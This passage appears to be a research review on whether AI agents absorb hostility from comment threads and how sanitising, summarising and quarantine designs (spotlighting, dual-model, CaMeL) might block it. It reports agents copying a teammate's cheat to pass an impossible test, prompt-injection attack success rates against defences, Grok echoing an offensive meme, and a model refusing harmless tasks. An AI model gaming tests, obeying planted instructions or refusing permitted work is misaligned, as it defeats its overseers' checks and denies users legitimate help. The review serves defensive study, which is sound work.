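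The user's message therefore does move these directions before the reply begins. We don't yet know whether a hostile thread moves them toward anger. Only one of the eight prompts criticised the assistant, by calling its last answer unhelpful, and none contained insults or an argument between other people. Even if a hostile thread does strengthen the anger direction, the reply may not be angry. When a user asked for ways to keep young, lower-income people spending on a game of chance, the anger direction was active throughout the model's reasoning, but the model refused and then offered other help.

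When the researchers artificially strengthened the "angry" direction, the model's answers to people with implausible beliefs became harsher, so the directions influence what the model writes. They also compared Sonnet 4.5 with its raw version, before training as an assistant. At the colon, the trained model had weaker "spiteful", "obstinate", "playful" and "enthusiastic" directions, and stronger "reflective" and "gloomy" ones. Lower starting odds of hostility might look roughly like this inside the model, although nobody has measured those odds directly.

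The model also has separate directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. They work the same way when the researchers replace "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". A model reading a quarrel can therefore represent one person's anger without treating it as its own. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything. The Luo Lab at Stanford University calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about those in biological brains.

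### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Few studies have tested whether current agents pick up hostility from each other, but there is strong evidence that some pick up other bad conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The rules prohibited writing code that produced the expected answer for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated.

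Other agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which the software labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Vaid planted records containing different numbers of accepted cheats. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

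Luna's rate was 44% when it could see no cheats, much higher than its 7% when working alone. Vaid traced a similar gap in an earlier experiment to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see one.

Vaid favors an explanation similar to the one about norms in people, in which agents treat the word "accepted" as permission. Agents copied the same code far more often with that label than without it, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when they also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Vaid also measured how far the model's internal state moved along a direction representing permission to cheat. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is explicit permission, the model scored 0.49 after an accepted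 cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the label's own effect on the score is unclear, but a teammate's cheating did raise it.

Agents could also learn from the record how to pass an impossible test, and this probably explains much of the copying. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The effect of repeated examples also fits this explanation. For GPT-4.1, the first cheat in the record multiplied the odds of cheating by about 62, and the next two by only about 1.6 each, as we would expect if the agent learned the trick mostly from the first example.

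Hostility lacks several of these features. Cheating let the agents pass their task, while an insult rarely helps an agent. The cheat was also new to the agents, whereas every large model can already produce insults. Developers train assistants specifically against abusive language, and the low rates of toxic replies under abuse suggest that this training works better than a written rule against cheating. Vaid's results show that how an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves among others, but they don't measure how often it would copy an insult.

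A comment thread has no "accepted" label either. The nearest equivalent is probably a like, and its effect on people isn't straightforward. *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness* (Yang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found that on Gab, a social network that tolerates hate speech, likes and approving replies to a hateful post were associated with less toxic posts by the same person in the short term. Some of this may be because posts picked for being hateful tend to be followed by milder ones whatever the response.

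### Dose, persistence and recovery

In people and in Vaid's agents, the first bad example seems to matter most. On CNN.com, the first flagged post was associated with about 3.7 times the odds of a later post being flagged, and each of the next three with a further increase of about 2.3 times, though heated threads inflate both numbers. Assistants show no clear rise or fall in hostility as abuse continues, partly because they produce so few hostile replies.

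The larger difference is that people carry their mood and their sense of the rules from one thread to the next, while a model without memory carries over nothing. Even within a conversation, Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that stayed active throughout, though their methods could have missed one. The emotion directions reflected what was relevant to the next few words, and the model could draw on earlier text when needed.

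Some of Vaid's agents saw an accepted cheat on one problem and then moved to a new problem with an empty record. When they stayed in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it hadn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But those notes came from programming tasks, and notes about a quarrel might carry more of its tone.

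Recovery differs for the same reason. People cool down with time, but an agent that returns to a thread after a week reads the old insults exactly as they were. Deleting every copy of the insults ends their influence immediately. New text can also counteract old text. In Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate's warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84 when the record had no labels. The warning was much less effective when the cheat was labeled as accepted in the record, and 82% of agents cheated despite it.

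For people, being the target seems to matter a great deal. Nobody has published the equivalent test for models, which would aim the same insult at the agent in one version of a thread and at another commenter in the other. The separate directions for the present speaker and the other speaker would let a model distinguish the two cases, but that doesn't mean it would respond to them differently.

### Why we can't rank the percentages

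Any ranking of people and models by how easily they are led would depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or odds. Troll comments in the quiz experiment raised the share of trolling by 12 points, while a flagged opening post on CNN.com was associated with a rise of only 1.4 points. But the increase in odds was larger on CNN.com, a factor of about 1.85 compared with 1.65 in the quiz experiment. Since the choice of measure reverses the order of two studies of people by the same researchers, a comparison between people and models is even less secure.

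The studies also differ in what they counted as hostile and in how many tries each person or model had. The quiz experiment sampled 667 different people, whereas 84 runs of one model all sample the same system and so provide little evidence about other models. For example, no one could have guessed Vaid's result for Claude Opus 5.5 from the results for GPT-5.6 Luna.

To rank people and models fairly, researchers would need to give both the same paired comparison, with one reply each and judges who don't know which replies came from a model. Tantucci and Culpeper's study of parking disputes came close, but in it ChatGPT predicted other people's lines instead of replying as itself.

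## Does cleaning or summarising the thread protect the next reply?

Cleaning worked well in the most direct test so far, which removed hostile comments before any other model read or summarised them. A summary alone also seems to pass on less hostility than the raw thread. But a summary can describe a fight without containing an insult, so a toxicity classifier won't flag it. Some of the study's figures conflict, and no other group seems to have repeated the test on current models.

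### One hostile reply in 200 discussions

Wang and colleagues took 200 posts from Reddit's r/politics, excluding any that scored above 0.5 on Detoxify. Language models wrote a chain of four replies under each post. The paired comparison described earlier changed only the first agent's instructions, from constructive to hostile. The later agents' prompt told them to act as engaged users. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini.

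In some versions the agents relied on a running summary of under 80 words, which the model updated after every reply. The researchers measured three things. The first was the average shift, $\Delta\mu$, which is how much higher the later replies scored on average in the hostile version.

The second measure was the 95th percentile of toxicity scores among later replies in the hostile version, meaning that only the most toxic 5% scored that high or higher. It can reveal a few highly toxic replies that would barely raise the average if most replies were mild.

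The third was what the paper calls the sub-threshold propagation gap, or the hidden gap for short:

$$\text{SPG}(\tau) = E\big[\text{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \text{tox}(M_t) < \tau,\ \text{hostile}\big] - E\big[\text{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \text{tox}(M_t) < \tau,\ \text{constructive}\big]$$

$M_t$ is the summary at a given moment, $v_{t+1}$ is the next reply, $\text{tox}$ is the Detoxify score and $\tau$ is the threshold, here 0.5. The researchers kept only the moments when the summary would pass a toxicity check, and compared how toxic the next replies were in the two versions. If the agents read only the summary, and a summary that passes is harmless, the gap in toxicity should be about zero.

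### What the later agents picked up

| What the later agents could read (GPT-4o mini) | Average shift | 95th percentile | Average score of the last reply | Hidden gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier messages | 0.268 | 0.93 | 0.143 | – |
| Only the message they were answering | 0.166 | 0.90 | 0.017 | – |
| That message and a summary | 0.168 | 0.93 | 0.147 | 0.140 |
| Only a summary | 0.012 | 0.68 | 0.033 | 0.097 |

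These shifts are large compared with the average for later replies in the constructive version, which was only about 0.001. By contrast, the assistants that Takács tested wrote toxic replies less than 2% of the time under steady abuse. Part of the difference may be that these agents were playing Reddit users, while Takács's answered as assistants. That can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated participants in the study by Tsirmpas and colleagues also played ordinary users and didn't become more toxic around trolls.

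A chain is also close to a worst case. When Wang and colleagues let the discussions branch, a single hostile reply had less influence. The average shift for agents that could read everything fell to 0.107 with three replies to each message and to 0.025 with five. When the hostile agent posted repeatedly, the shift rose to 0.225 and 0.060 respectively.

Adding a summary to the message an agent was answering barely changed the average shift, but it made the hostility last longer. Toxicity in the last reply averaged 0.147 with the summary, but had almost disappeared (0.017) without it. This is probably the study's best evidence that summaries carry hostility forward.

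The paper's main result is the hidden gap of 0.140. Every summary passed the classifier, yet the replies that followed were much more toxic in the hostile version. But the agents writing those replies also read the message they were answering, and the first agent was answering the hostile reply itself, so we can't tell how much of the 0.140 came from the summary.

The gap of 0.097 is more relevant because those agents read only the summary, but it's hard to reconcile with their average shift of 0.012. All of their summaries passed the threshold too, so it excluded nothing and the two measures should be similar. Since scores can't be negative, both figures can be right only if the hidden gap covers at most about 13% of the later replies, and the paper doesn't identify those replies. The 95th percentile doesn't fit either, because if one reply in 20 scores at least 0.68, the average must be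 at least 0.034. That percentile matches another condition's to four digits, so it may be a copying mistake. The evidence that summaries carry some hostility is better than the evidence for how much they carry.

### Conflict without insults

In an invented example of how a clean summary could do this, Sam calls cyclists parasites in a thread about a bike lane, and Priya answers angrily.

| What the summariser read | Summary |
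|---|---|
| The raw comments | Sam says cyclists only care about themselves. Priya rejects this and questions Sam's motives. Neither side will back down. |
| Comments with the insults removed | Sam worries that the bike lane will take away parking. Priya thinks it will make the road safer. |

Both summaries would probably score close to zero for toxicity. But the first describes two camps attacking each other's motives, and the next comment in such a thread is usually another attack, while the second describes a disagreement about a road.

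In the experiment, the prompt asked the summariser for "the key points and tone" of the discussion, so keeping the conflict was partly its job. How much conflict survives depends on such instructions. Hua, Chernogor and colleagues (2024), in *How did we get here?*, had GPT-3.5 summarise Reddit debates with the final comments cut off, then predict from the summary alone whether each debate would turn toxic. Predictions were right 58.3% of the time from ordinary summaries and 67.3% from summaries focused on tone and tactics, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, the ordinary summary lists the arguments about capitalism but doesn't mention that the speakers became aggressive. Asking for only the arguments might therefore protect an agent's next reply, but Hua and colleagues didn't test replies.

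A summary with no quotations can still contain enough conflict to make a hostile comment predictable. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) had the open model Qwen 2.5 summarise discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The summaries stopped before the first toxic comment, and the prompt prohibited any quotation or technical detail. From these summaries, the model identified 86% of the threads that later turned toxic, and 95% of its warnings were correct. These figures come from the best of four cut-offs on the same threads, and performance was lower on a separate collection. Predicting a hostile comment from a summary doesn't prove that the summary would cause one, but a raw model writes by predicting the next comment.

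### Cleaning before or after the summary

Wang and colleagues compared several places to intervene, always with a threshold of 0.5.

| Protection (GPT-4o mini) | Average shift | Hidden gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewrite the finished summary if it is toxic | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Keep toxic replies out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Rewrite toxic replies before storing or summarising them | 0.007 | 0.0006 |
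| Replace toxic replies with a placeholder before storing or summarising them | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

They conclude that agents should sanitise a thread before summarising it. Classifiers recognise hostility mostly by its insults, and a summariser removes the insults but keeps the conflict. A classifier that checks only the finished summary is therefore likely to miss the hostility.

The experiment doesn't isolate the order, though. The rewriter changed only summaries that scored above 0.5, and no summary in the unprotected version did, so it should have had nothing to rewrite. The remaining gap of 0.086 suggests that a toxicity threshold is a poor test for summaries, not that rewriting them is useless. The researchers didn't try rewriting every summary regardless of its score. It's also unclear why the average shift fell from 0.168 to 0.024 when the rewriter was added. Something else may have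 differed between the two runs.

Keeping toxic replies out of the summary also means acting before summarising, but the gap with this method was 0.103, probably because the next agent still read the hostile message directly. Both successful methods also cleaned that message, so they may have worked mainly by hiding the insult from the next agent. To test the effect of order alone, researchers would have to let agents read only the summary, then compare cleaning the text before it is summarised with cleaning the summary itself.

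The near-zero results also come from an easy case. The published examples of the hostile agent's messages score above 0.9, so the classifier could hardly miss them. Once a placeholder had replaced such a message, the later agents read nearly the same thread in both versions, which left little to cause a difference. Public threads contain plenty of sarcasm and contempt that score below 0.5 and would get past the filter. Detoxify did both the filtering and all the scoring, so any hostility it failed to remove could also be missing from the results.

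Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other. It reports that at least 99% of summaries scored below 0.03 and none reached 0.5, so their average could be at most about 0.035, but the reported average in the hostile version is 0.085. The placeholder method's 95th percentile, 0.26, requires an average toxicity of at least 0.013, but the reported shift of 0.003 implies an average of about 0.004 if the constructive version stayed near 0.001. Its true shift may have been at least 0.012, which would still be a large improvement on 0.168.

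### The same defences on Llama

Wang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, whose parameters they could change. Agents using this model could read the whole thread as well as the summary. If a reply scored above 0.5, the output filter replaced it with a placeholder. Transcript control rewrote toxic replies before they entered the thread, and memory control rewrote toxic summaries.

| Protection (Llama 3.1 8B) | Average shift | 95th percentile | Hidden gap |
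|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.90 | 0.015 |
| Output filter | 0.061 | 0.65 | 0.014 |
| Preference training | 0.061 | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| Memory control | 0.081 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| Transcript control | 0.031 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Transcript and memory control | 0.011 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Both controls and preference training | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Transcript control was clearly the best single defence, which agrees with the GPT-4o mini results. It's less clear why the output filter did worse, because the paper describes the two almost identically, and both catch a toxic reply before anyone else reads it. Perhaps the filter didn't cover the first agent's hostile message.

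The filter's 95th percentile of 0.65 is also odd, because a filter that replaces everything above 0.5 can't leave 5% of posted replies at 0.65 or more. The researchers must have scored the drafts before the filter replaced any. The table therefore shows how often Llama still wrote hostile drafts, and readers of the thread would have seen fewer hostile replies than that.

For the preference training, the researchers paired replies from the same point in the two versions of a discussion. They used about 4,000 pairs to train Llama to make the constructive version's reply more probable, and the hostile version's reply less probable, when given the hostile thread. The training roughly halved the average shift, whether used alone (from 0.130 to 0.061), with transcript control (from 0.031 to 0.016) or with memory control (from 0.081 to 0.041). The similar reduction in all three cases is more convincing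 than any single comparison. But the most toxic replies remained very toxic, and the researchers don't mention using separate posts for training and testing, so the benefit could be smaller on new threads.

Adding preference training to the two controls lowered the shift from 0.011 to 0.006, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The results therefore don't quite support Wang and colleagues' claim that every part of the full combination is necessary.

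The Llama results also give little support to the idea of a hidden channel. Llama's hidden gap without protection was about a tenth of GPT-4o mini's and less than two standard errors from zero. Rewriting the finished summary left a slightly smaller gap than cleaning the replies did. This is the reverse of the rule about order, but it too could be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama has stronger safety training, but stronger resistance to hostility doesn't fully explain a tenfold difference in the hidden gap, because Llama's average shift without protection wasn't much smaller than GPT-4o mini's.

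### When an agent's own words come back

Cleaning replies before storing them also stops an agent from rereading its own hostile comments. But the comments can return by other routes. After Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, people asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, searched the web for one and found a viral meme about the earlier incident. A filter on the thread would have missed the meme because it arrived through a search.

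xAI responded by changing the system prompt. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the new version told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk or xAI. An instruction like this leaves the old text in the context and depends on the model to disregard it.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. The study dealt with a model's earlier mistakes rather than hostility. Before each new answer, a helper model restated what the user had asked for. When the helper could see the assistant's mistaken replies, accuracy on two of three kinds of task was lower than with no helper. Telling it to use only what the user had said didn't close the gap. Hiding the mistaken replies from it worked much better. On one set of deliberately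 difficult coding tasks, the full method raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 15.8% to 64.4%. This is the nearest independent support for cleaning text before another model condenses it. But a mistake can mislead a helper about the task, and an insult may not affect a summariser in the same way.

Dropping an assistant's earlier replies often does little harm in ordinary chat. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that models rely too heavily on their earlier replies and can carry over errors and habits of style. When the researchers replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, four models, including GPT-5.2, generally answered about as well as before. But agents that use tools need a record of what they did. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, deleting all the assistant's turns reduced success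 on a tool-use test to 0%, because this also removed the results of earlier actions.

### Stored notes and newer models

Other 2026 studies tested how stored text affects newer models, but none measured hostility. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* found that notes about traits such as impatience changed the actions of seven frontier models in situations where the traits were irrelevant. *Recalling Too Well* compared three memory systems with plain chat history on scientific questions. Models gave in to users' beliefs two to four times as often with the memory systems, so condensing a conversation into notes can strengthen its influence.

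*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) reports contrasting results. An older DeepSeek model learned to write long answers from stored examples of long answers, but the effect fell by 84% when a model condensed the examples first. The examples didn't make DeepSeek V4-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 write longer answers. Liu did only a few runs, including just one with Claude, and answer length is very different from hostility. Together, the three studies show that stored notes can influence some current models, but not whether notes about a quarrel would make a reply hostile.

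Notes can also reach people who weren't in the original conversation. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that serve several people from shared notes and apply one person's information where it doesn't belong. An agent that takes notes on a quarrel could likewise apply them in a friendly thread.

### When the insult is what the reply must address

If a commenter calls immigrants vermin and says they should leave, a sanitiser might turn this into "I'm worried about immigration", and the agent might reply that the concern is understandable. Everyone else in the thread can still see the original comment, so the agent appears to agree with it. This is the contextually offensive agreement that Baheti and colleagues described, and the reply's toxicity score would be close to zero. Wang and colleagues say protections should preserve coherence, relevance and quality,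 but they report only toxicity, so this failure wouldn't show up in their results.

Research on rewriting suggests that this is a practical problem. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) excluded hate speech as unsuitable for rewriting and had the model Qwen-Max rewrite 5,132 milder comments. Human annotators rejected 2,856 of the comments as still too toxic and 709 as not toxic in the first place. They accepted the model's version unchanged for only 482 of the remaining 1,567. The team also tested 17 models and found that even the strongest tended to produce rewrites that were too polite. In one example, a furious complaint about a late delivery becomes so courteous that the customer service agent misjudges it.

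Rewriters can also refuse the task or lose the original meaning. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini because it refused less often than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o mini still refused to rewrite some toxic texts. *Text Detoxification* (2025) reports that DetoxLLM, an earlier system built for the task, removed toxicity effectively but kept little of the original meaning. An operator therefore has to decide what the agent should read when rewriting fails.

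Losing what the commenter said matters most for agents that are supposed to answer abuse. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024) argues that a good response addresses the toxic content directly and shows that someone has noticed it, which generic statements may not do. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) also finds an advantage in fitting the response to its context. An agent can't tailor its response this way if cleaning or summarising has removed the comment's content.

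A labelled placeholder, such as "insult aimed at immigrants", might be a reasonable compromise, because the agent would know there is something to object to without seeing the original wording. Plain placeholders worked at least as well as rewriting on GPT-4o mini, but the study didn't test labelled ones, which would put some of the conflict back into the thread. If the agent only has to answer a question about train times posted below the quarrel, it doesn't need the label or the insult.

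## Can the thread be kept away from the model that writes the reply?

Developers can keep the thread away from the model that writes the reply by having a separate model read it and pass on only limited information. They designed this arrangement, known as quarantine, to stop strangers from planting instructions for an agent, and the stricter versions do that well. Nobody seems to have tested any version directly against hostile tone. If the reading model can only fill in a form, it should keep most of the hostility away from the writing model. But some of the most secure designs control only what an agent does, so the thread can still affect its wording.

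### Marking the thread as data

The weakest protection leaves the thread in the context of the model that writes the reply and labels it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes marking the start and end of untrusted text with special symbols, or replacing every space in that text with a symbol. In both cases, the system prompt explains the marking and can tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. *StruQ* (2024) uses structured queries, which put instructions and data in separate parts of the input, and trains the model to obey only the instructions part.

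Neither method stops a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed set got past spotlighting, but more than 95% succeeded once the researchers adapted the attacks to it. None of the 12 defences it tested, including StruQ, was robust to adapted attacks. Fixed attacks can also get through. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents do tasks such as banking and messaging while reading text that may contain planted instructions. With GPT-4o mini, spotlighting lowered the success rate of fixed attacks only from 58.6% to 51.7%, and it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 66.7% to 59.6%.

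Marking the thread as data, as spotlighting does, leaves every insult in the model's input. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of planted instructions, and that Gemini could still summarise the marked text nearly as well, so a model could presumably still recognise the tone of a marked quarrel. Hostile text seems to influence a model most when the model treats it as a pattern to continue. Labelling the thread as data might therefore help by making the model more likely to answer it than to continue it, but this is a guess.

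### A reader that writes a note

The next step is to let one model read the thread and describe it in free text to the model that writes the reply. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) limits these descriptions to short hints. When GPT-5.2 fixed software bugs using hints of at most 100 characters, it solved 62.5% of them, compared with 61.2% when it read the bug reports itself. The attack success rate fell from 97% to zero, or to 4.7% when the researchers adapted the attacks to the design. Running two models cost about twice as much. With another model and 200-character hints, overall performance on the AgentDojo benchmark was also unchanged, but the agent completed 14 of 21 workplace-messaging tasks instead of 19.

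The length limit works because, as Hu and colleagues observed, attacks on the strongest models tend to need a lot of text. But a few words are enough to convey tone. From "Sam is trolling again and Priya has had enough", which is 46 characters long and contains no instruction, the model writing the reply can infer that it is joining a fight. Free-text summaries have the same problem because the thread's framing survives in them.

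The closest thing to a test of whether this design reduces hostility is an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which some agents read only a running summary of the thread. Those agents seemed to pick up far less hostility than agents that read the whole thread, though the study's figures for the summary-only agents conflict.

### A reader that fills in a form

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) use one model to read untrusted text and another to act. The first can pass the second only whole numbers, decimals, yes/no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. Instructions can't fit into these fields, and neither can an insult unless the developer put it on the list.

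| Task and model | Completed, no protection | Completed, fixed fields | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Arranging meetings, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing bugs, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The shopping agent shows how a form can remove tone. The reader turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The model that chose the product saw only the median scores and the number of reviews, so a furious review had no more influence than a calm one with the same scores.

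The meetings agent is more like an agent in a public thread because it has to answer a stranger. The reader reduced each email to a list of suggested times, and a model that had never seen the email wrote the answer. This worked well because the times are nearly all that matters in these emails. Bug reports contain explanations that are hard to fit into fields, and the agent handling them succeeded about a third less often. Many questions in a comment thread are probably closer to bug reports.

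The form doesn't guarantee that its answers are right. Jacob and colleagues note that an adversary could still trick the reader into filling in irrelevant or misleading values.

### Protecting the action but not the wording

The strictest designs prevent untrusted text from adding any action to the agent's plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model chooses the actions and never receives the untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but can't use any tools, and ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a label. The planning model can have the software post the output stored under that label, but can't read it.

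CaMeL, a 2025 system, develops this idea further. Its planner writes a complete program before any model reads the untrusted text. The software tracks where each piece of data came from and can block an action that breaks the operator's rules.

Neither design controls what the quarantined model writes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that planted text can't add an action to a dual-model agent's plan, but it can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text hidden in the calendar can't make the assistant do anything else, but it can change the body of the email.

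When an agent's only action is to post a reply, the wording of that reply is nearly all that matters. If the quarantined model drafts it, that model has read the whole thread, just as an unprotected model would have, so even the most secure kind of design might not improve the reply's tone at all.

The planner could write the reply instead, but it would have to do so without reading the thread. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which a user asked the agent to look at two people's websites and send them feedback. The planner, which couldn't see the websites, wrote in advance that one had a "clean design" and "very informative" content. Apart from a planted instruction, that site contained only a line naming its owner and an email address. The researchers counted the task as completed. The message would also score very low for toxicity, but in a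 hostile thread the same method could produce a warm reply to a threat.

### What the strict designs cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness, on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work.

| Model | Tasks completed, no protection | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% → 0% |
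| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test, so its task figures cover only the other 45. The newer models lost much less with CaMeL than the older ones did, but they also had less to gain from it, since they resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

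The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked the same way. One agent pasted a stranger's text into a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. Sending such text through a separate channel stopped these attacks but lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate further, to 66.0%.

All five models tested by Ma and colleagues completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, by 25 to 51 percentage points. These newer results don't support *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. For four of the models, the largest loss was in workplace messaging, where agents have to work with what other people wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from completing 20 of 21 messaging tasks to completing 5. In Hu and colleagues' bug-fixing test, a dual-model agent whose reader couldn't pass any information to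 the planner completed no tasks.

These losses may be smaller for an agent that only replies to comments. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from fixing the plan before seeing the data, and such an agent follows nearly the same plan every time. The agent would still be slower, since *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt. The benefit also depends on the implementation. *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear reduction in attacks from a CaMeL-style control, though it limits that conclusion to its own adaptation.

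### Matching a tone without obeying it

All these attack figures measure whether an agent carried out a planted instruction. An agent that ignored the instruction but wrote a sneering message would pass. The figures are therefore weak evidence about contagion, because a model can copy the tone of a text without following any instructions in it.

Grok seems to have done this in public threads. *@GrokSet* reports that Grok occasionally copied the style of users who wrote with aggressive slang or profanity. The researchers also read a selection of replies and found none in which Grok complied with a directly harmful request, such as one for help making a bomb. Resisting harmful requests evidently didn't always keep Grok from picking up a bad tone, though a request typed by a user isn't quite the same as an instruction hidden in a web page.

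It wouldn't be hard to test whether quarantine keeps a thread's tone out of the replies, by running a paired comparison with each design. Researchers would also need to check whether each reply answered the question, because an agent that posted the same polite thank-you under everything would show no contagion.

### A hostile thread as a form

In a hypothetical thread about a town's plan to end its night bus, Dana writes that only 12 people a night use it and uses a slur for the drivers, many of whom are immigrants. Omar answers, "Great plan, the nurses can fly home." Dana replies that she knows which stop Omar uses and that he should watch his back. Then Lee asks the agent whether the figure of 12 is right and when the bus stops running.

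The reader turns this into four fields.

| Field | What the reader enters |
|---|---|
| Question, from a list | Check a passenger figure; give the last day of service |
| Factual claims, as a type and a number | Passengers per night: 12 |
| Who is addressed | The agent |
| Hostile thread? | Yes |

The writer looks up the council's data and replies, "The last night bus runs on March 31. The council counted 41 passengers a night in January, not 12." The reply is correct and civil, and the writer's input never included the slur.

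Let $F$ be the completed form. If the writer sees nothing else from the thread, then

$$\text{contagion} = P(\text{toxic reply} \mid F_{\text{hostile}}) - P(\text{toxic reply} \mid F_{\text{neutral}})$$

where the two forms come from the hostile and neutral versions of the thread. If the forms are identical, contagion is zero. If they differ only in the last field, hostility can reach the writer only through a single yes or no, and the operator can test both settings before launch. This assumes that the reader fills in the other fields correctly, but the reader has read the abuse and may make more mistakes in a hostile thread.

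The form also leaves out important information. Omar's comment is sarcastic, and a reader that took it literally could record it as support for the plan. If Lee had asked what people thought, the agent might have wrongly counted Omar as a supporter.

Losing the threat is more serious. The hostility field would be "yes" for ordinary name-calling too, so the agent would post the bus times below a comment that someone should report. A separate field for threats could trigger an alert that sends the original comment to a human moderator, without showing it to the model that writes the reply.

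Lee might instead have asked whether it was acceptable to call the drivers that. The writer couldn't give a useful answer without the word or its target. A preset choice such as "slur against immigrants" would help in the same way as a labelled placeholder, but the developer has to think of the categories in advance, and coded insults change quickly. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* lists both politeness and relevance among the qualities of a good answer to abuse, and a form makes it easier to write a polite reply but harder to write a relevant one.

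*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) includes a prompt that could be used for part of the reader's job. Under this prompt, a model has to find the true facts in a toxic exchange, turn each into a question with a short answer, and rewrite the exchange in neutral language. The prompt was designed for cleaning data, but a replying agent also needs the false claims. A reader that kept only true facts would drop Dana's figure of 12, which is the one Lee asked about.

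### Fresh context and separate memories

A simpler form of isolation is to start every thread with an empty context. This keeps hostility in one thread from affecting replies in the next, though it doesn't protect replies within the hostile thread. Peters-Gill and colleagues recommend something similar for agents that serve several others, because a record of earlier conversations may contain text from untrusted sources. Vaid's experiments suggest that a fresh start can help, since a teammate's cheat had much less influence once a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

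An operator can also limit what the agent reads within a thread. In the reply chains that Wang and colleagues studied, hostility died out sooner when agents read only the comment they were answering. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which a separate model reads each document alone so that one document can't influence how a model reads another. In a comment thread, this would make sarcasm harder to detect, since Omar's remark makes little sense without Dana's.

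Agents that keep notes could have a separate memory for each community, so that notes from a hostile forum never load in a friendly one. There seems to be no published test of this either. Separate memories would keep hostility from spreading between forums but wouldn't reduce it in the forum where it started, and an agent that learned from its own notes there might adopt the forum's tone, as people do. The agent would also have no record in one forum that a new member had threatened people in another. A single yes/no field shared between the memories could preserve that warning without sharing the notes about the quarrel.

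## Can a model be trained or steered to resist hostile context?

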